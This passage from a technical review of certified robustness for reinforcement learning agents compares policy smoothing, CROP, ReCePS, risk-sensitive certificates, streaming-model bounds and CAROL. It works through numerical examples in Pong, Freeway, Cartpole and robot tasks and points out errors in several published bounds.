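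Kumar and colleagues object that earlier certificates cover only non-adaptive adversaries, and Mu and colleagues make the same objection to CROP in particular. The objection is correct about the proof behind GRE, which treats the perturbations of an episode as one fixed list of numbers and adds random noise to the list. The proof does not cover even an attacker that responds only to the current state of the game, because earlier noise has already affected that state through the agent's actions.

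CROP's bounds are still valid. An episode budget of B = ε√T includes every attack within the per-step budget. With this B, CROP's percentile formula is identical to the policy-smoothing formula, which the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma proves for adaptive adversaries. CROP's mean bound is also valid because it is never higher than the lower bound from policy smoothing.

Mu and colleagues also found that CROP's bound on the mean is much weaker than policy smoothing's, and suggest this may be because CROP focuses on per-step perturbations. But the way CROP bounds the loss is enough to explain the result, because its bound is weaker even when both methods assume the same combined perturbation.

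### ReCePS: a larger set of attacks that is easier to search

ReCePS, the method of Mu and colleagues, treats an attack as a change in the probability of each possible episode. Let z be the factor by which an attack multiplies the probability of an episode, and J the return of that episode. The mean return under attack is the average of zJ over attack-free episodes. Finding the attack that minimises this average is too hard, because the set of distributions an attacker can produce has a complicated shape.

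ReCePS replaces this set with a larger one that is simpler to describe. It measures the distance between the two distributions by an f-divergence, which is the average of f(z) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The larger set contains every distribution whose divergence is at most κ, a threshold chosen to include every attack within the budget. The set also contains distributions that no attacker could produce, so the floor may be too low, but it is never too high.

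The remaining problem is to minimise the average of zJ, given that the average of f(z) is at most κ and the average of z is 1, since probabilities must add up to one. The standard technique, called duality, puts a price on each condition. With the prices fixed, the worst z can be found separately for every episode, and the result is

θ − νκ − ν · (average of f\*((θ − J)/ν)),

where f\*(x) is the largest value of xz − f(z) over all z ≥ 0. (Mu and colleagues print an equivalent formula with rescaled variables.) Every choice of θ and ν > 0 gives a valid floor, so a computer only has to search two numbers for the highest one.

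For l2 attacks, Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence, in which f(z) = max(z − λ, 0) − max(1 − λ, 0). They tune the parameter λ to get the best certificate. When λ is at least 1, the dual simplifies to

floor = θ − κ(θ − J_low) − λ · (average of max(θ − J, 0)).

J_low is the lowest return that has any chance of occurring without an attack. The formula allows the attack to make every bad episode λ times as likely, and also to turn a share κ of all episodes into the worst possible ones. For Gaussian noise and an episode budget B, the share is

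κ = Φ(B/2σ − σ ln λ/B) − λΦ(−B/2σ − σ ln λ/B).

### Is ReCePS tighter than policy smoothing?

The example agent from the previous section makes at least one, two and three crossings with probabilities 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60. It averages 2.49 crossings, 0.51 short of three. For B = σ, the best choice is λ ≈ 1.57, which gives κ ≈ 0.25. With θ = 3 and J_low = 0, the ReCePS floor is 3 − 0.75 − 0.80 = 1.45, while policy smoothing guarantees 1.75.

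| Event | Policy smoothing | ReCePS with λ = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 crossing | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| At least 2 crossings | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| At least 3 crossings | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Mean return | 1.75 | 1.45 |

ReCePS gives a looser bound than policy smoothing because it has to use the same λ for every threshold. The best λ is different for rare and common failures, and the policy-smoothing formula corresponds to choosing the best λ for each threshold separately. The two methods agree for a yes-or-no outcome because there is only one threshold. If both methods use the exact distribution of returns, the ReCePS bound against l2 attacks can match the policy-smoothing bound but cannot be tighter.

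Mu and colleagues claim the opposite, that their bound is always at least as tight. Their argument uses Jensen's inequality, a rule about weighted averages, with the probabilities of reaching each threshold as the weights. Such weights must add up to 1, but in the example, the probabilities of reaching at least 0, 1, 2 and 3 crossings add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 3.49. They also argue that dividing the return into thresholds loses information, but nothing is lost in Freeway if there is a threshold at every whole number of crossings.

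Something else must therefore explain the higher floors that they report on Cartpole and Freeway. The algorithm chooses θ and ν from 1,000 episodes, then plays 10,000 new ones to estimate the average in the formula, with a Hoeffding margin and 99% confidence. Using new episodes is sound because θ and ν might otherwise fit chance variation in one sample. The advantage over policy smoothing appeared at larger budgets, especially in Freeway, and shrank as σ increased.

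The most likely explanation is J_low. The dual is valid only if no possible return is below θ − ν, but an algorithm that solves the dual on 1,000 sampled returns can check this only for those returns. In effect, the algorithm treats the lowest sampled return as the lowest possible return.

Suppose an agent makes three crossings in almost every episode but none in one episode out of 10,000. There is a 33% chance that all 11,000 sampled episodes have three crossings. The algorithm then finds no lower return that an attack could make more likely, so it guarantees three crossings for every attack budget. The Hoeffding margin does not help if its range also comes from the sample. The table compares this result with policy smoothing at 99% confidence, using the same sampling margin for all thresholds.

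| B/σ | Best valid floor, given the true distribution | Policy smoothing, from the sample | ReCePS, with J_low from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.99 | 2.62 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.87 | 1.66 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.09 | 3 |

The apparent advantage of ReCePS grows with the budget, as it does in the experiments. At B = 4σ, its floor is far above any that the return distribution can support. The middle columns show that policy smoothing can be much too conservative when its sampling margin is wide. Some of the reported gain could therefore be legitimate, if Hoeffding's inequality gave a tighter margin than the one used for the baseline.

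On this account, more noise would also reduce the advantage, because it lowers B/σ and produces more bad episodes in the sample. Mu and colleagues explain the effect differently: noisier returns make the averages in the optimisation less accurate. One could test the two explanations by running both methods on the same episodes with J_low set to the lowest return the game allows. If the advantage disappeared, it came from the missing low returns.

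ReCePS takes 0.016 seconds per budget to calculate a floor on Cartpole, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing, and both take about 0.03 seconds on Freeway. The time saved on Cartpole makes little practical difference, because playing the episodes takes far longer than either calculation.

### Other norms and attacks on actions

Mu and colleagues present ReCePS as more general because it also covers l1 attacks, where the sum of all absolute changes during the episode is limited. For these attacks they use the total variation distance, which is the hockey-stick divergence with λ = 1. Their printed threshold, 2Φ(ε/2σ² − 1), cannot be right because it equals 0.32 even when there is no attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) proves the correct threshold, 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where ε is the budget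 for the whole episode.

Even the corrected certificate guarantees nothing beyond what policy smoothing already does. The l1 norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its l2 norm, so policy smoothing's guarantee for an l2 budget also covers every attack within an l1 budget of the same size. For an agent that wins 95% of its points and a budget equal to σ, total variation gives a floor of 0.95 − 0.38 = 0.57, while policy smoothing gives 0.74. The policy-smoothing floor is also the best possible for l1 attacks when only the winning rate is known, because the worst-case attack changes a single number, which makes the two norms equal.

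ReCePS was the first method to certify the return against an attacker who changes the agent's chosen action at a limited number of steps. The agent protects itself by sometimes taking an action other than its preferred one. Suppose it takes its preferred action with probability 0.9 and the only other action with probability 0.1. If an attacker reverses the preference at one step, the probability of either action changes by a factor of at most 9. Reversing it at K steps can therefore make no episode more than 9ᴷ times as likely. An agent that fails in 0.1% of episodes without an attack would fail in at most 8.1% after two reversals.

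ReCePS uses a Rényi divergence, which averages powers of such ratios instead of taking the largest one, and tunes the divergence's order to get the highest lower bound. In Cartpole, where the agent has two actions, more randomness made the certified return more robust. This protection works only if the random choice comes after the attack, so it fails against an attacker who controls the robot's motor and can replace the final action.

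### When the whole perturbation can be placed in the first step

ReCePS, by Mu and colleagues, and the method by Li and colleagues both calculate their thresholds as if the attacker used its entire budget on the first observation. Mu and colleagues do this to simplify the analysis and cite Kumar and colleagues. Li and colleagues call it an assumption and argue that an initial perturbation affects everything that follows, but that doesn't rule out a later perturbation doing more harm.

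For Gaussian noise and l2 budgets, no assumption is needed. By the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma, an adaptive adversary can change the probability of any set of episodes by no more than the worst-case shift of the first observation could. This bounds the hockey-stick divergence for every λ. Any other f-divergence is a weighted sum of hockey-stick divergences, so the same reduction holds for it. The result also covers l1 budgets, because they allow only a subset of the l2 attacks.

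It does not cover everything that Li and colleagues claim. They state their method for the lp norm with any finite p ≥ 1, but derive thresholds only for l1 and l2. When p is greater than 2, an attacker can achieve a larger l2 perturbation by spreading its budget over more frames. In the l4 norm, for example, a budget of 1 allows a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 9 on a single 84 × 84 frame, but about 29 when spread over 100 frames. A certificate based only on the first frame would not cover these attacks.

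The reduction does not apply to attacks on actions either. An attacker who may change ten actions has to change them at ten different steps, so the analysis must cover the whole episode.

### Guarantees for a risk-averse objective

Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to users who care about bad episodes more than the mean suggests. They replace the mean return by its exponential utility,

U = (1/β) ln(average of e^{βJ}), with β < 0.

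U is the certain return that a risk-averse user would value as much as the uncertain one. For negative β close to zero, U is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so variation in the return lowers it. If an agent wins 90% of its points in shortened Pong, its mean return is 0.9. U is 0.84 for β = −1 and falls to 0.45 for β = −5, because a more negative β gives more weight to the lost points.

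The derivation requires one change to the ReCePS dual. Since β is negative, an attacker who wants to lower U has to raise the average of e^{βJ}, which is the same as lowering the average of −e^{βJ}. Li and colleagues therefore put −e^{βJ} in place of J:

v = max over θ and ν > 0 of [θ − νκ − ν · (average of f\*((θ + e^{βJ})/ν))].

No attack can then raise the average of e^{βJ} above −v, so the floor on U is (1/β) ln(−v). As in ReCePS, the algorithm uses a small sample to choose the two variables and a larger one to estimate the average.

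This floor limits how often very bad episodes can happen, although a single episode's return can still fall below it. If U is at least u under every attack, the probability of a return of x or less is at most e^{β(u − x)}. With β = −1 and u = 5, for example, at most 1.8% of episodes can have a return of 1 or less. The floor on U is also a floor on the mean, because risk aversion never makes U higher than the mean.

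The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on risk attitude as doubling β. Li and colleagues normalise the rewards in their experiments so that the exponentials don't become too small for a computer to handle. Their β of −0.6 therefore applies to the rescaled rewards.

Policy smoothing can provide the same kind of guarantee without the dual. It already limits the probability of falling below each threshold, and these limits together determine the worst average of e^{βJ}. For the agent with up to three crossings, β = −1 and B = σ, U is 2.17 without an attack and at least 1.33 under attack. With an exact return distribution, the hockey-stick dual cannot give a higher floor on U, again because it uses one λ for all thresholds.

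The l2 threshold formula that Li and colleagues print is also wrong. It has ln λ/(2ε) where it should have σ ln λ/ε, with ε again the budget for the episode. The two agree only when σ = 0.5 or λ = 1. Switching the observations from metres to centimetres multiplies ε and σ by the same factor, so it should leave the threshold unchanged, but it changes the printed one. With σ = ε = 0.05 and λ = 1.57, the printed formula gives a threshold of about 0.00003 instead of 0.25, so the enlarged set no longer contains all the attacks. If their code uses the printed formula, some of their l2 floors are too high.

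They tested the certificate on Cartpole with σ = 0.2, on a machine replacement problem with σ = 0.5, and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, with σ = 0.05. The budgets ranged up to 1, which is 20 times σ in Lunar Lander. At that ratio, noisy observations with and without an attack hardly overlap, and the theory cannot rule out any possible return. The floor then depends almost entirely on the lowest return assumed to be possible. If that value comes from the sampled episodes, a higher floor at such a budget may only mean that the sample contained no worse episode.

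## Why the guarantees weaken as episodes get longer

The policy-smoothing floor, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), does not contain the horizon T. If the attacker has the same episode budget B for 10,000 steps as for 10, the floor changes only if p, the agent's success rate without an attack, changes. But an attacker who has tampered with a camera can alter every frame it records. This attacker has a budget of ε per step, so the combined perturbation can grow with the length of the episode, reaching B = ε√T.

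### How the budget adds up

With a per-step budget, the guaranteed success rate is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − (ε/σ)√T).

Suppose an agent succeeds in 99% of episodes, whatever their length, and the attacker may change each observation by up to a tenth of the noise level, so ε/σ = 0.1. The table compares policy smoothing with CROP's mean bound for this agent. The figures come from the two formulas, not from an experiment.

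| Steps | Policy smoothing | CROP's mean bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.63 | vacuous |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | vacuous |

CROP's mean bound subtracts 0.08√T from the success rate, so after about 157 steps it guarantees nothing, even for an agent that always succeeds when it isn't attacked. The proof allows a constant half as large, which extends the limit to about 628 steps.

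For an agent with a success rate p of 99%, policy smoothing guarantees a success rate of at least one half under attack for up to 541 steps. Raising p to 99.9% increases this limit only to about 955 steps. Halving ε/σ quadruples the limit, but if the attacker's ε is fixed, this requires doubling the noise σ, which usually lowers p.

The required noise can become impractically large. An attack that changes every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one grey level has a combined l2 size of 3.3 over 100 frames. Keeping B/σ at 1 then requires noise with a standard deviation of 3.3, more than three times the difference between black and white. Zhang and colleagues certified every frame of their Pong agent against this attack. Their certificates do not add up the attack's size across frames, because the all-steps condition compares ε with the smallest radius, however many steps there are.

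### A game in which the loss really grows with √T

The tightness proof for policy smoothing uses a one-step game in which the attacker spends the whole budget B at once. An attacker with a per-step limit cannot do that, so a better formula might still exist for this weaker attacker. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) takes the tightness of the existing certificates as a sign that their dependence on length may be unavoidable, but the policy smoothing proof does not quite show this.

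A simple game rules it out. The true observation is the number 0 at every step. The agent adds its noise and reports the result as its action, and the environment keeps a running total of these actions. At the end, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the total is at most

c = σ√T · Φ⁻¹(p),

and otherwise it gets nothing. Without an attack, the total is a sum of T independent noise draws, so its standard deviation is σ√T and the agent succeeds with probability p.

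The attacker adds ε to every observation, which raises the total by εT. The success rate becomes

Φ((c − εT)/(σ√T)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√T/σ),

which is exactly the floor. With σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and T = 1,000, the threshold is about 74 and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 32, but the attack adds 100. The agent succeeds in 20% of episodes, as in the table. The perturbations all push in the same direction and grow with T, while the noise draws partly cancel and grow only with √T.

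So no formula that uses only p, ε, σ and T can give a higher floor. A vehicle that estimates its position by adding up speed readings faces much the same problem as the agent in this game. One that regularly checks its position against a landmark can correct earlier errors, but the formula gives both the same floor if they have the same p.

### How much the returns vary

For returns with many possible values, the loss also depends on how widely they vary. Suppose the return without an attack has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that it exceeds a threshold x is Φ((μ − x)/s). Under attack, policy smoothing guarantees at least

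Φ((μ − x)/s − B/σ) = Φ((μ − sB/σ − x)/s).

This is the same distribution moved down by sB/σ, so the certified mean is

μ − sB/σ.

When B = σ, an agent with a mean return of 100 is guaranteed a mean of at least 90 if its returns have a standard deviation of 10, and at least 98 if the standard deviation is 2.

The effect of longer episodes depends on how s grows. The table compares two tasks in which the agent earns one point per step on average. In the first, the agent sorts parcels, and a mistake with one parcel doesn't affect the next. The rewards are nearly independent, so s grows with √T. In the second, a robot chooses a route at the start, and the route determines how much it earns at every later step, so s grows with T. The table assumes ε/σ = 0.1 and s = 10 in both tasks at 100 steps. Its values are again calculated, not measured.

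| Steps | Certified loss when sorting parcels | Certified loss when choosing a route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points (10%) | 10 points (10%) |
| 400 | 40 points (10%) | 80 points (20%) |
| 2,500 | 250 points (10%) | 1,250 points (50%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 points (10%) | 10,000 points (100%) |

Whether longer episodes weaken the guarantee therefore depends on how long the effects of mistakes last. The guaranteed share of the return stays the same if the effects are brief, and shrinks with √T if early events decide the episode. If the budget is fixed for the whole episode, the lost share falls as 1/√T for the parcels and stays constant for the route.

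An early mistake tends to affect later reward more in Cartpole than in Freeway. A fall in Cartpole ends the episode, so the agent loses all later points. In Freeway, the agent starts again from the same side of the road after each crossing.

CROP's mean bound doesn't distinguish between the two tasks because it uses the range of possible returns instead of how much returns actually vary. If each step can earn between 0 and 2 points, the bound is vacuous after about 39 steps in both tasks.

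Assuming that returns are normally distributed is generous at large budgets. At 2,500 steps, B/σ is 5, so the floor depends on how often returns fall about five standard deviations below the mean. In a normal distribution, this happens in about three of every ten million episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes is too small to confirm that a real agent's bad episodes are that rare.

### The ceiling set by the number of test episodes

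Even if an agent succeeds in all 10,000 test episodes, they certify a success rate of at least one half only up to B/σ ≈ 3.4. With ε/σ = 0.1, B/σ reaches this limit after about 1,200 steps. The following table gives the same calculation for other numbers of test episodes.

| Test episodes, all successful | Largest B/σ with a floor of one half | Steps at ε/σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 360 |
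| 10,000 | 3.4 | 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5 | 2,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.4 | 2,900 |

Playing 100 times as many episodes adds only about 900 steps, and each episode takes longer to play. At the speed of Kumar and colleagues' shortened Pong, a million episodes of 2,000 steps would take about 100 days on one graphics card.

CROP's percentile bound has the same ceiling, which Wu and colleagues consider high enough in most cases. With their 10,000 episodes of 500 steps, the largest ε for the median is 3.43σ/√500, or about 0.15σ. In Freeway with σ = 1, this allows a change of 39 grey levels in one pixel at every step. In Pong, where a σ of at most 0.03 suits nearly all the agents, it allows a change of little more than one grey level.

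### A wider range of Q-values

CROP's action certificates can also weaken over long horizons, because the certified radius shrinks as the range of Q-values widens. A Q-value is a sum of future rewards, so without discounting its range can grow in proportion to the number of steps left. But the gap between two actions' Q-values often stays the same, because a single move may gain or lose one point however long the game lasts.

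Suppose the two best actions differ by one point and lie in the middle of the range, with σ = 0.5. Leaving out the sampling margin, the formula gives these radii:

| Range of Q-values | Rescaled values | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.0063 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 and 0.4995 | 0.00063 |

Sampling makes this worse. With 10,000 noisy copies, a one-point gap can't be certified once the range exceeds about 41 points. The number of copies needed grows with the square of the range, so a range of 1,000 points requires about 6 million.

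Discounting limits how far the range of Q-values can grow as episodes get longer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the range can't exceed 100, and it gets close to that limit within a few hundred steps. In Pong, the range grows even less because points are rare. If a point is scored every 80 steps, the discounted value of all future points lies between about −1.8 and 1.8, whether the game ends after 5 points or 21. Policy smoothing uses only the returns, so the range of Q-values does not affect it.

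### The full game of Pong

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on the full game of Pong as well as on the shortened one. They trained separate agents for the full game, and each took about 12 hours to train, nearly the same as for the shortened game. An episode took between 3.8 and 4.7 seconds, so playing 10,000 of them for the certificate takes 11 to 13 hours.

In shortened Pong, the smoothed agent's certified floor was higher than an undefended agent's score under attack, but in the full game it clearly was not. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the full-game certificate vacuous. This standard differs from calling a certificate vacuous only when its floor is the worst possible score, which is −21 in the full game.

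They give two related explanations. First, the worst case behind the theorem is a game in which one perturbation affects all future rewards as much as possible. In Pong, a perturbation has little effect beyond the current point, because the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over to the next round but the ball's position does not. Second, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds to lower the average reward, while the agent's tolerance for noise does not grow.

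Suppose an attacker needs a budget of b to win one point from an undefended Pong agent. In the shortened game, this lowers the agent's return from 1 to 0. In the full game, the agent still wins 21 to 1, for a return of 20. A smoothed agent that wins 95% of its points averages 19.9 even without an attack, so its guaranteed return at this budget cannot be higher than the undefended agent's. To win 21 points and the game, the attacker needs a budget of b√21 ≈ 4.6b. A certificate that is useful at this budget needs about 4.6 times as much noise as one for a single round, and that much noise may hide the ball from the agent.

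But the theorem itself can still give a good lower bound for the full game. Suppose a smoothed agent wins each point independently with probability 0.95. The standard deviation of its score is then only 1.1, so the certified loss should be small. Estimating the score distribution is a more serious problem. For the full game, Kumar and colleagues used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which adds the same margin, 0.0136, to the estimated probability of falling below each possible score. The table gives the hypothetical agent's certified mean score with the exact score distribution, with this margin, and with a separate estimate for each score, as Kumar and colleagues used in Cartpole.

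| B/σ | Exact distribution | One margin for all scores | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7 | 14.4 | about 18 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 1.7 | about 13 |
| 3 | 15.3 | −12.8 | about 1 |

The score can fall from 21 to −21 in 42 one-point steps, and this agent almost never loses more than the first eight. The common margin still allows a 1.36% probability of losing each of the other 34. An attack with a budget of 2σ could raise that probability to 42%, so each of these steps lowers the certified mean by 0.42 points, or 14 points in total. Shortened Pong has only one step, so it avoids this problem.

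If every round is as fragile as the theorem allows, an attacker who divides a budget of 2σ evenly over the rounds can lower the agent's mean score to about 18.4, which is close to the exact floor of 17.1. Loosely connected rounds therefore explain why the undefended agent is hard to beat, but the sampling margin may explain much of the low floor. How much it explains depends on the scores that Kumar and colleagues' agents achieved. If those scores varied widely from game to game, the theorem would give a low floor even without that margin.

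### The same growth in privacy research

The √T can also be derived from differential privacy, which underlies one of the defences against poisoned training data too. In one version of the theory, a number μ measures how easily someone who sees only noisy data can tell two inputs apart. If the inputs differ by at most r and the noise has standard deviation σ, then μ = r/σ. Further computation on the noisy data cannot increase μ.

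Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, use this theory to certify image classifiers that look at the same image several times, with new noise each time. What the classifier does in a later look may depend on the results of earlier ones. Two looks with values μ₁ and μ₂ combine to

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

For T observations with a per-step budget ε, this gives μ = ε√T/σ, the same quantity that policy smoothing subtracts from Φ⁻¹(p).

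For a classifier that takes k looks with noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, Lyu and colleagues prove a certified radius of

[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)] / (2√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)).

When all k looks have the same noise σ, this is the usual formula with σ/√k in place of σ. Four looks with noise σ give as much information about the image as one look with noise σ/2, so the radius is half that of a single look with noise σ. Lyu and colleagues stress that looks chosen adaptively have the same radius as looks planned in advance.

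Their attacker chooses one perturbation and keeps it, while an attacker in a game can decide at each step how much of its budget to use. Results on "privacy filters", which *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies to image classifiers, cover this adaptive case too. They allow each μₜ to depend on earlier results, provided the sum of the squares stays below a limit μ² fixed in advance. If μₜ is the size of the attacker's perturbation at step t divided by σ, this limit corresponds to the episode budget B, with μ = B/σ. Privacy theory therefore confirms Kumar and colleagues' formula, including for adaptive attackers.

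Lyu and colleagues also vary the noise between observations. Their classifier uses a first, very noisy observation to find the important part of the image, and masks the rest before the second observation. Against l∞ attacks, masking allows less noise in the second observation. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points.

An agent could vary its noise in a similar way. With a per-step budget and a noise level σₜ at each step, the quantity to subtract is ε√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_T²). Suppose 90 of 100 frames in a Pong rally are idle. With noise of 0.4 on the idle frames and 0.1 on the ten critical ones, the agent gets almost the same guarantee as with noise of 0.25 on every frame, but it sees the ball much more clearly on the critical frames. Each idle frame then adds only a sixteenth as much to the sum as a critical one, so long idle stretches weaken the guarantee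 only slightly. The agent would have to choose each noise level based on the noisy frames it has already received. Against an episode budget, varying the noise this way makes the guarantee weaker, because the attacker can spend the whole budget on the frames with the least noise.

Guarantees based on privacy theory also weaken as images get larger. Under an l∞ budget of ε, an attacker can change all d pixels at all T steps, for a combined l2 perturbation of ε√(dT), so adding time steps has the same effect as adding pixels. Lyu and colleagues cite several proofs that the factor √d is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

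### Certificates that do not depend on length

In their streaming paper, Kumar and colleagues obtain a guarantee that does not weaken with length at all. It covers models that process a continuous stream of data, such as a program that listens for spoken words. At each step, the model makes a prediction from the last w inputs, and a score between 0 and 1 measures how good the prediction is. The attacker may perturb some inputs more than others, as long as the average l2 size of the perturbations is at most ε. If the model adds Gaussian noise to each input, an attack can lower its average score by at most

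w · [2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1].

The expression in brackets is the total variation distance between the noise distributions with and without a perturbation of size ε. The proof replaces the clean inputs with the perturbed ones, one at a time. Each replacement can lower a prediction's score by at most the corresponding distance, and it affects at most w predictions because the input leaves the window after that. The total loss therefore grows in proportion to the length of the stream, so the average loss stays the same. The distance grows more slowly as the perturbation gets larger, so the bound is largest when the attacker perturbs all inputs equally.

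With ε/σ = 0.1, the average score can fall by at most 0.08 if the window is w = 2 inputs long and by at most 0.40 if w = 10, whether the stream has a hundred inputs or a million. At w = 26, the bound guarantees nothing. The same bound applies if the attacker can alter an old input again in every window, as long as ε is the average size of all these perturbations.

Kumar and colleagues tested the certificate on recordings of spoken digits mixed with background noise, and on motion-sensor data from which a model recognised activities such as walking and sitting. Their main experiments used a window size of w = 2, and smaller windows gave stronger guarantees. The smoothed models always scored higher under attack than the certificate guaranteed.

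The bound is not tight, because it ignores how well the model performs without an attack. For an accurate model, the gap to the best certificate for a single image is substantial, although Kumar and colleagues consider it small. With w = 1, the streaming bound equals the total variation floor for l1 attacks, which was well below the policy-smoothing floor at a success rate of 95%.

The certificate does not carry over to agents because it assumes that the model's predictions have no effect on later inputs. This assumption holds in speech recognition, where getting a word wrong does not change the rest of the recording. But if a Pong agent moves its paddle the wrong way, all the later frames of the rally are different, so the effect of the perturbation continues after the window ends.

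A variant of the summing game shows the error. Suppose the agent receives 1 point at every step t at which the running total is at most 2.33σ√t. Without an attack, it averages 0.99 points per step. The agent acts only on the current observation, so w = 1, and with ε/σ = 0.1 the streaming formula would bound the loss at 0.04. But an attacker who adds ε at every step lowers the average over 1,000 steps to about 0.56. The bound fails because the environment's running total still contains every earlier perturbation, even though the agent has no memory of past observations.

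The guarantee therefore depends on how long a wrong action continues to affect the environment. If the effects die out after k steps, each observation can influence only k rewards, and the streaming argument works with k in place of w. In Pong, k is about the length of a rally. With k = 100 and ε/σ = 0.1, the bound is vacuous because it multiplies a loss of 0.04 by 100. A per-step limit on the attacker helps because the combined perturbation over 100 steps is at most ε√100 = σ, so the average loss is at most 2Φ(0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.38 for any number of rallies.

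Pong does not quite meet this condition, because an attacker can influence how the next round begins. A guarantee for each round would need a lower bound on the agent's winning rate from every starting position the attacker could cause. Test games without an attacker may never reach the worst of these positions.

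## Certificates that use the environment's dynamics

Policy smoothing's guarantee can weaken with √T because it must hold even in environments where every perturbation does lasting damage. Many controllers correct their own errors, for example by steering a robot back when it is pushed slightly off course. A certificate can take this into account only if it includes a model of how the environment responds to actions.

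### Following a set of states

Suppose a robot at position s on a line tries to reach 0. It observes its position as o and moves halfway back, so its action is a = −0.5o and its next position is s + a. If the attacker adds δ to the observation, the next position is

s − 0.5(s + δ) = 0.5s − 0.5δ.

Suppose the robot starts at 1 and the attacker's budget is 0.1 per step. After one step, the robot is between 0.45 and 0.55. In general, if its position can vary by r in either direction, its next position can vary by 0.5r + 0.05. The attacker adds at most 0.05 at each step, but the controller halves the effect of all earlier perturbations, so the variation never exceeds 0.1, however long the episode lasts.

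A careless calculation loses this guarantee. Interval arithmetic gives a variation of 0.5(r + 0.1) in the action and adds it to the variation in position, for a total of 1.5r + 0.05. The calculated set therefore grows by more than half at every step, although the true set stays small. As in the toy Pong controller, this method treats related quantities as independent, here position and action, even though a robot further to the right also moves further to the left.

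| Step | Positions the attacker can cause | Positions according to separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.04 to 0.21 | −0.11 to 0.36 |
| 10 | −0.10 to 0.10 | −5.67 to 5.67 |

After each step, the robot earns 1 point minus its distance from 0. Without an attack, it collects 9.0 points in ten steps. Under attack, the exact sets guarantee at least 8.1 points, while the separate intervals guarantee only −7.0.

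Boxes also lose precision when a state has several coordinates that influence each other. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. If each new box must enclose the rotated previous box, then after ten such rotations the final box is 32 times as wide as the true square.

### CAROL: boxes through a learned model

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, apply this idea to robots whose dynamics are unknown. Their framework, CAROL, trains a neural network to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. It then pushes boxes of states through the policy and this model:

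1. Start from one sampled state.
2. Widen the box of possible states by ε, so that it contains every observation the attacker could show.
3. Compute a box that contains every action the policy could choose.
4. Push the states and actions through the model, and widen the result by the model's error bound ε_E.
5. Add the range of possible rewards to the total, and repeat from step 2 until the horizon.

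The lower end of the total is the worst return from that starting state. The calculation covers adaptive adversaries because the boxes contain the result of every allowed perturbation.

In Yang and colleagues' example, the agent starts in state 1 and uses the observed number as its action. The next state is the sum of the state and action plus random noise, and the reward is the same sum without the noise. Over two steps, the mean return is 6 without an attack. With ε = 0.5, the boxes give a range from 4 to 8, and the attacker can reach 4 by lowering both observations by 0.5. The attack can shift the state by up to 0.5 after one step, 1.5 after two and 3.5 after three. A tighter calculation would not narrow the range, because the policy itself amplifies errors.

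CAROL handles randomness by sampling. It assumes that each next state is the sum of a predictable part and noise that does not depend on the state or action. It samples the noise for a whole episode, computes the worst return under that noise, and averages the results over N episodes. The worst attack can differ between episodes, so the average also covers an attacker who knows the environment's noise in advance.

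Policy smoothing uses random noise as part of the agent's defence. Yang and colleagues mistake this noise for the attack when they describe policy smoothing as a defence against random perturbations and call their own attacker stronger. The advantage of their method, CAROL, is that it can certify an agent that acts without added noise.

CAROL also uses the bound to train the policy. It computes the gap between the ordinary return in the model and the worst-case return, and increases a penalty while the gap exceeds a chosen limit. In the experiments, this gap covered only one step at a time, so training never directly rewarded a good bound over a long horizon. Working with boxes about doubled the time per training step.

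### How far CAROL's certificates reach

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated walking and running robots. They computed the floors for ε = 1/255, about 0.004, using tighter linear bounds of the kind CARRL uses. CAROL's floors were higher than those of agents trained with its base algorithm, with Zhang and colleagues' penalty or with RadialRL. However, episodes last 1,000 steps, and the floor was already poor at 10 steps for Ant, a four-legged robot, and at 20 steps for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

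The agents did much better in complete episodes under a known attack. The attack's per-step budget was 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 for the other two robots.

| Robot | Base algorithm, no attack | Base algorithm, attacked | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 2,874 | 3,290 | 3,201 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,617 | 3,784 | 3,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 2,315 | 5,822 | 3,962 |
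| Ant | 4,052 | 406 | 5,697 | 5,362 |

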